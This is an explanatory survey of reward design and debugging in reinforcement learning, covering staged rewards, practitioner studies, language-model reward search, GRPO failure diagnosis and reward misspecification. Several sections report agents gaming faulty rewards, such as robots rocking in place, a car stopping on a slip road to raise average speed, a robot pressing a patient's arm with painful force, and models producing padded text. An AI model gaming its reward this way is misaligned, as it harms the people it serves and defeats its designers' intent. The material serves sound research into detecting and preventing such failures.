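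$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The weights add to one, which keeps the size of the reward roughly stable. For the mobile robot, the bonus for reaching the goal is outside this formula. Training starts with $w = 0$. When the task reward levels off, the program raises $w$ to its target over 200,000 steps. It stores both parts of the reward with every step of experience, so it can recalculate old rewards with the new weight.

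An agent that has not begun to learn also has a flat curve, so the program waits until the task reward exceeds 1.5 times the average of a random policy. This safeguard works for positive rewards, but it would need to be changed for the walker. If a random walker averages −100, the threshold is −150, and a walker that has learned nothing will pass.

| Tasks | Task measure | Full reward from the start | Behaviour terms added later |
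|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks, target $w = 0.5$ | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Four robot-arm tasks, target $w = 0.25$ | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, three target weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The averages cover two learning algorithms with only three seeds per setting. Averaging also hides tasks on which the method made no difference or made results worse. With one algorithm, the average full reward for a simulated swimming fish fell from 0.51 to 0.38, although results varied widely between seeds. Freitag and colleagues also cite a study of self-driving trucks in which a staged reward was largely ineffective.

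The exact timing of the switch mattered little, although switching after 250,000 steps was worse than switching later. Even the early switch was better than using the full reward from the start. Introducing the behaviour terms all at once worked nearly as well as raising their weight gradually, so the benefit probably came from learning the task first.

If the agent keeps succeeding under the final reward, the term had only made the right behaviour hard to discover, as with the walker's fall penalty. An agent that learns the task and then abandons it when the term arrives suggests misspecification. Suppose that doing the task earns $b$ points per step from the task part and costs $c$ points through the behaviour part, while doing nothing earns and costs nothing. Doing the task is worthwhile only if

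$$(1-w)\,b > w\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad w < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.4$, the limit is 0.43. Above it, the reward favours inactivity, and no training schedule can change that. This may be why, at a target weight of 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the staged method.

The mobile robot is a clearer case. Freitag and colleagues moved the bonus for reaching the goal into the task part of the reward, so the bonus's weight fell as $w$ rose. Ignoring the goal then became the better policy for agents trained with soft actor-critic.

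### Revision by trial and error

Many designers change the reward by trial and error until the agent behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. Knox and colleagues found something similar in driving research.

A change to the reward can compensate for a fault elsewhere. If the learning rate is ten times too small and the program uses plain gradient updates, multiplying the reward by ten will get the agent to learn. The designer may conclude that the reward was too weak and leave the learning rate wrong. The enlarged reward may then cause trouble as soon as someone corrects the learning rate.

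Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's success depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, using a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Task performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers discarded reward functions that obviously favoured the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196.

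They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward and each group of settings, then ranked the rewards by the task measure. They also compared four algorithms, which takes more computing, using 107 rewards that practitioners had written. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
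| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C (a related actor-critic method) | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward ranks above another with the first setting, it has a 53.5% chance of doing so with the second, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

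Some of this disagreement must be noise, because ten agents per reward leave a margin of error and many rewards may be about equally good. Ranking the rewards twice with identical settings would show how much. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the most extreme cases many more times, and the differences remained. With one reward, the agent stayed fed for an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 steps over 2,000 episodes when the discount factor was 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8. Another reward had scored 232,055 with a variant of the deep Q-network in the original ten runs. Its estimated range in 30 new runs was 95,000 to 183,000, so choosing an extreme case had exaggerated the effect. Rewards can therefore overfit to a setting, but probably less often than the table suggests.

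The researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from a simple reward for being fed, yet 97% of participants added shaping. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each.

More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most had rated how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points per step, or a discounted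 total of 30 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that leaves for the food has only a $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it loses a point for every step it spends both hungry and thirsty on the way back.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had overfitted it by the researchers' definition. That is, one of their earlier rewards beat the final one by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with the deep Q-network variant for one that scored 1,031. But 20,000 is only 2% of the million steps in 5,000 training episodes, and comparing several rewards across three algorithms makes a gap that large more likely to arise by chance. The test also replaced each participant's own algorithm and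 settings, so it does not show whether the final rewards worked better with those.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once, as an adjustable setting, to help the algorithm learn. Retraining with a second learning rate or algorithm before accepting a revision would also be sensible. In an ablation, the shortened reward starts at a disadvantage if the engineer tuned the settings for the full reward, so each version should then get its own small sweep of those settings.

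### Language models that revise rewards

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the trial and error of reward design with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one and keeps the reward whose agent does best on the task measure. It then gives the model a record of how that measure and every reward term changed during training, and prompts it for 16 revisions. The model may change a weight, rewrite a term's formula or add a new term. Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

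The per-term figures are included to help explain why a reward failed, since the task measure shows only that it did. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The researchers used PPO settings tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured the experts. They also trained agents with each final reward in five new runs, so that the result did not depend on a single lucky run during the search.

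These results do not show how much the per-term figures helped. *RDA* (2026) points out that Eureka's model sees only numerical statistics for each term. *RDA* instead has a model examine images of the agent's behaviour to work out what went wrong.

The Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, provides a more direct test. It compares six published methods, most of them with the same number of training runs, and separately tests 30 design choices on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

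- testing the saved version of the agent that had the highest return under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

Feedback on individual reward terms was not among the choices that appeared to help. This does not show that it is useless, because many of the effects were too uncertain to tell whether a choice helped. With 30 comparisons and 95% confidence intervals, about one choice would appear to help by chance even if none did. The finding also concerns automated searches that try many rewards and keep the best. An engineer with time for only a few training runs has more reason to find out which term caused a failure.

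Later rounds of revision mostly adjusted weights and did not generally bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. Closeness to those reference rewards hardly correlated with the agents' scores.

A high score did not guarantee sensible behaviour either. Two of the researchers rated recordings of trained agents for whether they completed the task and whether they did so naturally. In HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly, and an observer could easily mistake them for untrained agents.

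To check whether the training algorithm was at fault, the researchers wrote fixed control programs without learning. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and another made it rock in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies, so the fault lies in the reference reward. In another benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

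An automated search that ranks candidates by a faulty reward will keep the candidate that exploits it best. Measuring net distance separately should reveal a robot that rocks in place, but it would miss one that hops along the track facing backwards, so someone still has to watch the recordings.

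## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A robot's policy network usually starts with random weights, but a language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins. During pretraining it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and developers have usually trained it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then treats each token as an action and, in most cases, scores only the finished answer.

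If the reward carries no information, a robot keeps flailing because it has never learned to do anything else, whereas a language model keeps writing about as fluently as before. Gibberish from a language model early in training therefore suggests that something has damaged the model or the process that generates its text.

### Where gibberish comes from

A model that chose at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.9 nats per token. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports a starting entropy of 0.188 nats for a model that answers questions by searching documents. That is about as random as a choice between 1.2 equally likely tokens. The book describes one practitioner's runs on one to eight graphics processors, so its figures are case reports rather than general results.

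The simplest test is to generate some text before the first update. If the text is already gibberish, the reward cannot be the cause, because no update has used it yet. One possible cause is the prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that adding the official chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, sharply lowered the accuracy of two Qwen base models.

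If the text is fine at first but breaks down right after an update, the engineer should check how the system copies the new weights from the training program to the program that generates answers. Verma lists a fault in vLLM, a program of the second kind, that produced gibberish after the first transfer. In another fault, the new weights never arrived, so the reward stayed flat no matter how well the training program worked.

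Gibberish that develops over 50 to 150 steps while the reward holds steady or rises suggests a fault in the reward. The model may have found that repetitive or padded text scores well, in which case its score from a separate judge will fall. Verma also describes models that start producing 256 tokens of garbage when all advantages are zero, and blames the KL penalty, the only term still acting. That explanation is doubtful, because the penalty pulls the model towards a reference version that writes fluently.

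### Comparing answers within a group

In GRPO, the advantage of the $i$-th of $G$ answers to a prompt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

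If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 16 answers | Mixed groups, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1%, a batch of eight prompts with eight answers each has a 53% chance of containing no mixed group, meaning a group with both correct and wrong answers. The average reward can hide this problem. A model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has an average reward of 0.5, which looks ideal, but none of its groups are mixed. Verma therefore recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards, split into all-correct and all-wrong.

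Verma nearly stopped a healthy run after misreading such a log. The run was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight answers per problem, and about 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss. In the other steps the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning. The overall success rate was therefore about 14%. If every problem had been equally hard, all eight answers would have been wrong only 29% of the time, so the problems must have varied widely in difficulty.

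When the reward levels off, Verma's rule is to change the reward if most groups are unanimous, and to stop training if groups still vary near the expected maximum. The rule can mislead when the success rate is high. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of groups of eight are all correct even though the reward is sound. Counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately avoids this mistake.

### Three reasons for all-wrong groups

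The tasks may be too hard, the program may mark correct answers as wrong, or the reward may have too few levels to separate near misses from nonsense. Reading a few dozen answers that scored zero often shows which is the cause. Correct answers among them suggest a fault in the program, near misses suggest that the reward needs more levels, and hopeless attempts suggest that the tasks are too hard.

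An engineer can test the answer extractor, the code that finds the final answer in the model's text, on correct solutions in several notations. It should accept both 1/2 and 0.5, for example. The engineer should also look for answers that hit the length limit. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model used all 512 allowed tokens on reasoning before it reached the final answer, and the extractor picked up an intermediate number instead. When the evaluation used a 2,048-token limit and a strict extractor, with reasoning mode off, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%. A one-point difference on 200 questions is well within chance.

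Verma advises requiring the answer in a fixed place, rejecting any text that lacks an answer there, and comparing values rather than characters. A lenient extractor that takes the last number in the text finds something in nearly every answer, so its log looks better even when the numbers are wrong. Another safeguard excludes answers that hit the length limit from training. In one run, most of the model's sound answers hit that limit, so the safeguard discarded most of the batch and learning stalled.

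The engineer can test whether the tasks are too hard by sampling many answers from the starting model. Verma once trained for 156 steps on a task that the model never solved, and the reward was exactly zero throughout. Sampling should cover many prompts, because even 64 answers to one prompt will all be wrong 53% of the time if the success rate is 1%.

Testing the model on a tiny task is another way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a flat reward. AgileRL's digit probe has only three possible replies, so if the model guesses at random among them, 96% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong replies. If the reward still stays flat, the fault is probably in the reward code or the training program. In later probes, the model has to combine two digits and then move along a line over several turns.

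The engineer can check whether the reward has too few levels by rescoring saved answers on a finer scale, without new training. For factual questions, a common choice is F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference. If answers in a group that had the same reward now get different scores, the original reward missed differences between them. But a person should check what the new levels measure. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Pierre Curie" has an F1 of 0.5, although it names the wrong person.

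### Format improves but accuracy does not

Designers often add a small reward for putting the answer in the required format, so that the model can receive some reward before it can solve the task. According to Verma, one of the most common complaints on community forums is that this reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

The way GRPO calculates advantages explains why a small bonus can have such a large effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns 0.2. If all eight answers are wrong but four have the right format, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is also 0.1. The well-formatted answers then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Four correct and four wrong answers would have the same advantages, and so would these eight if the format bonus were only 0.001. Once all the answers have the right format but all are still wrong,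 the advantages fall to zero and the model stops improving.

Verma recommends rewarding format only when the answer is also correct. This removes the misleading rise in reward, but it doesn't help a model that never answers correctly, because its reward is always zero. A faulty extractor can produce the same pair of curves, so the extractor is worth testing before changing the reward.

### A search agent with a five-part reward

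The same problem appeared in a more complicated form when Verma trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. With a reward for correct answers alone, its accuracy levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published system with 3 billion parameters. Verma then used a reward that summed five terms: F1, a reward for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

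By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 training collapsed, with answers running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma blames the structure of the sum, which rewards good conduct even when the answer is wrong, and argues that new weights would only move the loophole. This is right for ordinary GRPO, because if all answers in a group have the same F1, the other four terms determine the advantages, however small their weights. Verma also tried this agent with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, where smaller weights would weaken the effect.

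The record of what the agent did is less clear. Verma writes that it learned to search a lot, but the figures for step 1,000 show about one search per question, which fits the penalties better. The 6.9-point fall in accuracy may also be partly due to chance. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions from each dataset. With six datasets of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points.

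### The correctness gate

To remove the incentive, Verma multiplied the four conduct terms by a factor that depends on F1. If $C$ is the weighted sum of those terms, the reward is

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,C, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The factor in front of $C$ is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose one answer is entirely wrong but has a conduct score of 0.6, and another has an F1 of 0.5 and a conduct score of 0. The plain sum gives them 0.6 and 0.5, so it favours the wrong answer, while the gated reward gives them 0 and 0.5.

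The practical benefit of this smooth gate over an on/off switch is that it has more levels. Verma prefers the smooth gate for another reason, arguing that a jump in the reward would make the gradient unstable, but policy-gradient methods do not differentiate the reward itself.

The gate also switches off the penalties when F1 is zero, so a wrong answer after ten searches is penalised no more than a wrong answer after one. If the penalties are large enough to push $C$ below about −1.37, a perfect answer scores less than a completely wrong one. If hardly any answers earn any F1, the gate stays closed and the four terms have no effect. In that case, Verma suggests starting with imitation training, giving partial credit, or using easier questions.

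Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from improving its conduct at the expense of correctness. The trained agent still averaged 28.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for Search-R1.

### Removing parts of the reward

Verma then tested simpler versions of the reward. The last column below gives Verma's own assessment of the evidence. The next part of this section describes Clip-Cov, a method for controlling entropy.

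| Change | State of the experiment | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped near step 600 | Training collapsed; the agent searched excessively | Strong |
| Plain sum, no gate | Complete | Survived, but did worse | Strong |
| Gate of fixed strength | Complete | Worst of the structural changes | Strong |
| No Clip-Cov | Complete | Survived, but accuracy zigzagged | Strong |
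| No grounding reward | Partial: ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears essential | Moderate |
| No search penalty | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion | Weak, pending |
| No penalty for repeated queries | Queued | None yet | Pending |

From these runs Verma drew up a guide for working back from a symptom to a missing or weak part of the reward:

| Symptom | Part to suspect | Strength of evidence |
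|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | Correctness gate | Strong |
| Good accuracy that does not carry over to new questions | Grounding reward | Moderate |
| Excessive searching | Search penalty | Pending |
| Reward function gives wrong scores | Check for malformed calls and output format | "Diagnostic", with no ablation behind it |

Verma calls the guide a design hypothesis, and even its "strong" entries need care. The plain sum did not collapse in the ablation, although it had in the earlier run, so the missing gate cannot fully explain the earlier collapse. Verma accepts that the gate improves learning rather than preventing collapse. The excessive searching appeared when all four conduct terms were missing, so that run cannot show that the search penalty alone would have prevented it.

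### Too little randomness and too much

Verma also trained five versions of the search agent to control its entropy. In version 1, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers within each group became alike, their rewards converged, and learning stalled.

Versions 2 and 3 added a bonus for entropy. A small bonus did not stop the decline, and a large one made the model write incoherent text because the training objective now rewarded randomness itself. Version 4 raised the upper clipping limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens could increase faster, but this only delayed the collapse.

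Version 5 used Clip-Cov, which calculates for each token

$$(p_i - \bar p)(A_i - \bar A),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ its advantage, and the bars denote averages. A large value marks a token that was already likely and belongs to a successful answer, or an unlikely one in a failed answer. Updating either kind makes the policy less random. The program leaves roughly the top 0.02% of tokens out of the update. Entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings, reached about 0.73, and then declined slowly towards 0.64.

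Version 5's entropy was more than three times version 1's starting value, so no single entropy level indicates a healthy run. As a starting point, Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Other warning signs are a reward spread near zero, jumps in the KL divergence or gradient norm, and a growing share of malformed outputs. Verma finds that these signs often appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks down. If malformed outputs appear only in tests, the test and training programs may be using different chat templates.

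Version 5's accuracy on one dataset rose by 8.4 points between steps 500 and 750, while its entropy declined. The dataset has about 36 questions, so the rise amounts to three more correct answers and is weak evidence that the decline in entropy was harmless.

### Agents that act over several turns

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that act, observe the result and act again. It trained small Qwen models on a choice between uncertain payoffs (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a slippery grid (Frozen Lake) and a simulated shopping site (WebShop). With both PPO and GRPO, the agents improved at first on Bandit and Sokoban but later collapsed. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the models did well from the start.

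The collapsed agents looked repetitive rather than random. On Bandit, the model's reasoning varied early in training, but later it gave nearly the same response every time. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap", in which training keeps strengthening a phrase or shortcut that once earned a reward.

A drop in the spread of rewards sometimes gave early warning of a collapse in the average reward. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The spread can also fall because the agent is succeeding. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.22 as the success rate $p$ rises from 50% to 95%. On Frozen Lake, performance was close to optimal when the spread dropped. Reading the responses helps to tell a skilled agent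 from one that is about to fail.

Wang and colleagues then trained only on the prompts with the largest spread of rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of prompts extended the stable period from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less, perhaps because groups with identical rewards already have zero advantages.

They also found that agents rewarded only for success sometimes wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the environment, since the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

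### When generation and training software disagree

Large training systems usually generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with another, such as FSDP. Because of numerical differences, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the model is therefore trained on answers from a slightly different policy, although the method assumes they come from the policy being trained.

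A few tokens can disrupt training even when the average difference between the probabilities computed by the generating program and the trainer is tiny. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), an affected token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and only 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same text differed by about 0.001. Entropy and gradient norms rose sharply with the mismatch. Strict filtering kept the affected data out of training, whereas other remedies delayed the failure by only a few steps.

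Training can collapse when the program that generates text and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same text. In the training log, this can look like a reward that has started to favour gibberish. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separated the two explanations by building a generating program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and found that mismatch alone is a significant factor in triggering collapse.

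*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch grows with noisy gradients and with changes in the model during training, rather than being a fixed numerical error. The paper treats a surge in average answer length as an early warning, and its remedy is to lower the learning rate when this happens. So if a lower learning rate stabilises a run, the original rate may not have been the only fault.

Engineers can check for mismatch between the generation and training programs on a single batch before the first update. They calculate the probability of every generated token with both programs and look at the largest differences as well as the average. This comparison doesn't involve the reward. The ordinary clipping rate may not reveal the mismatch, because some trainers recalculate the old probabilities themselves, so the ratio of new to old probabilities starts at exactly 1. Mismatch can grow,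 so the check is worth repeating during training.

Attempts to speed up generation can make the problem worse. When Verma compressed the generating model's weights to 4 bits, 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, and generation was about 5% slower. A trainer can reweight each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that this does not correct for the preceding text, which also came from the generating program.

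### Better accuracy from random rewards

Pretraining also makes success harder to interpret. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

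A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so the average advantage of any token is zero, and without clipping the average update would be zero too. Clipping can bias the update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, PPO discards positive advantages for it but still applies negative ones, so random rewards lower the probability again on average. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so it never reaches this limit. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes solving problems in the style of computer code.

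Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and found that both random rewards and rewards for wrong answers improved this Qwen model, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. Part of the improvement may have come from the Qwen model adapting to the prompt format, which probably made its initial accuracy look lower than it was. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised answers in Qwen3-8B, but not in LLaMA or OLMo.

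Other findings do not fully fit either account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards did not reliably improve performance and sometimes reduced it. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and also found gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but contained random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The prompts contained no problems whose answers the model could have memorised, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

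An engineer who sees accuracy rise under a new reward can repeat the run with random rewards and compare the two. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by only 7.7 percentage points more than random rewards did. The comparison is more informative on problems published after the model's training data was collected, and when it is repeated on a model from another family.

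## When does early behaviour mislead about the reward?

Early behaviour can mislead about the reward in two ways. An agent can behave erratically when the main fault lies elsewhere, as with Frizza's jittering robot arm, or it can learn smoothly from a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

### How much the symptom proves

In an invented example, 100 training runs have failed and 30 of them have a reward design fault. After a tenth of the planned training, the agent is still erratic in 60% of those 30 runs and in 50% of the other 70.

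| Cause of failure | Erratic | Not erratic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design fault | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Something else | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Of the 53 erratic runs, 18 have a reward fault, so seeing the symptom raises the probability of a reward fault from 30% to only 34%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to 26%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

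$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{erratic})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{erratic})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.51.$$

The last fraction, 1.2, is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the symptom appears with the fault divided by how often it appears without it. Raising the probability of a fault from 30% to 90% would take a ratio of 21.

The starting figure of 30% is hard to replace with a measured one, because Nikanjam and colleagues did not count reward design faults and RLExplorer's real test programs included no badly designed reward. The figure should also differ between projects. If an engineer has just written a complicated reward and starts with a probability of 60%, the symptom raises it to 64%. For a reward that has already trained several agents, the probability might rise from 5% to 6%.

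Other tests can be much more informative. The next table continues the invented example. Each row starts from the probability in the row above.

| Result | Chance with a reward fault | Chance without one | Ratio | Probability of a reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is erratic | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Learning code passes its probes and a benchmark | 90% | 30% | 3 | 61% |
| A good demonstration scores no better than random movement | 50% | 5% | 10 | 94% |

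If the demonstration had scored well instead, the last probability would have been 45%. It would not have dropped to zero, because a reward can rank behaviour correctly and still be too sparse to learn from.

Multiplying ratios in this way requires each result to add new information. An agent that acts at random usually also has high entropy and a flat return. Treating these as three separate symptoms, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability to 43%, although the engineer has observed the same thing three times. Some observations add no information. For example, Jueng's agents walked into a pit whether it was worth 5 points or 20, so watching them could not show which reward was misspecified.

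A high return combined with a low success rate is much stronger evidence of a faulty reward than erratic behaviour alone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a reward, written by a language model, that paid 0.02 points for each forward step in a small grid world. The agent walked in circles and collected a high reward, but completed the task only about 5% of the time. A faulty optimiser would rarely produce that combination. However, an agent that still acts at random will not show it, even if the reward is faulty.

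### Orderly learning from a misspecified reward

All 100 runs in the example had visibly failed, but a misspecified reward can also produce a run that looks healthy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in four environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each environment, they defined a true reward, representing what the designer wants, and trained agents on flawed substitutes called proxy rewards, of which there were nine in total.

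| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell in more capable agents | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| | Speed counts only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Weight on health too small | No | No |
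| | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In separate tests, they varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

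In one traffic task, behaviour changed suddenly as network size increased. The agent controls a car that has to join a busy road, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, agents stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and all slow to 27 when another car merges at that speed. The average speed is then 27. If the merging car stays at a standstill, the average is $20 \times 30/21 \approx 28.6$, so the agent earns more reward by stopping, even though its passenger never arrives. An engineer who tested the reward only with a small network would have seen sensible driving.

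The glucose agents changed more gradually. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the patient's costs, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, but the larger agents' treatment still cost more overall. Whether this counts as misspecification depends on the patient, since someone who can easily afford the insulin might prefer the safer treatment.

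The researchers found these sudden changes by comparing agents of different sizes, not by following one agent through training. Two other results are more relevant to early behaviour. In *Riverraid*, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but later in training the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. The table still lists that proxy as harmless, probably because the table reflects the tests of network size. The researchers also measured how strongly the two rewards correlated across 30 attempts by the same agent, once before 1% of training was complete and once at the agent's highest proxy reward. Most correlations were strongly positive at both points, though somewhat lower in the trained agents. Only the proxy based on average speed had a negative correlation.

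The correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward is measured only on the behaviour sampled. Early attempts include good and bad driving but no car that waits on the slip road forever, so the two rewards mostly agree. An engineer who checked these proxies against early behaviour would have approved most of the ones that later failed.

Comparing a new agent with a trusted one did not reliably identify problematic agents. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that measure how much an agent's choices differ from those of a smaller agent with acceptable behaviour. Every detector they report had less than a 60% chance, on at least one of the five tasks, of rating a problematic agent as more unusual than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

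### Success and failure can rise together

Later research on language and image models found that a separate measure of quality eventually declines as training on a learned reward continues. An engineer who tracks a task measure could notice that decline. But Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case in which the agent learns something harmful even as task success rises.

Luo and colleagues studied robots trained with learned visual rewards, which are neural networks that score camera images of an attempt against a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026) had introduced one such network, also called Robometer, and reported that an earlier one, RoboReward, often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer had the same weakness.

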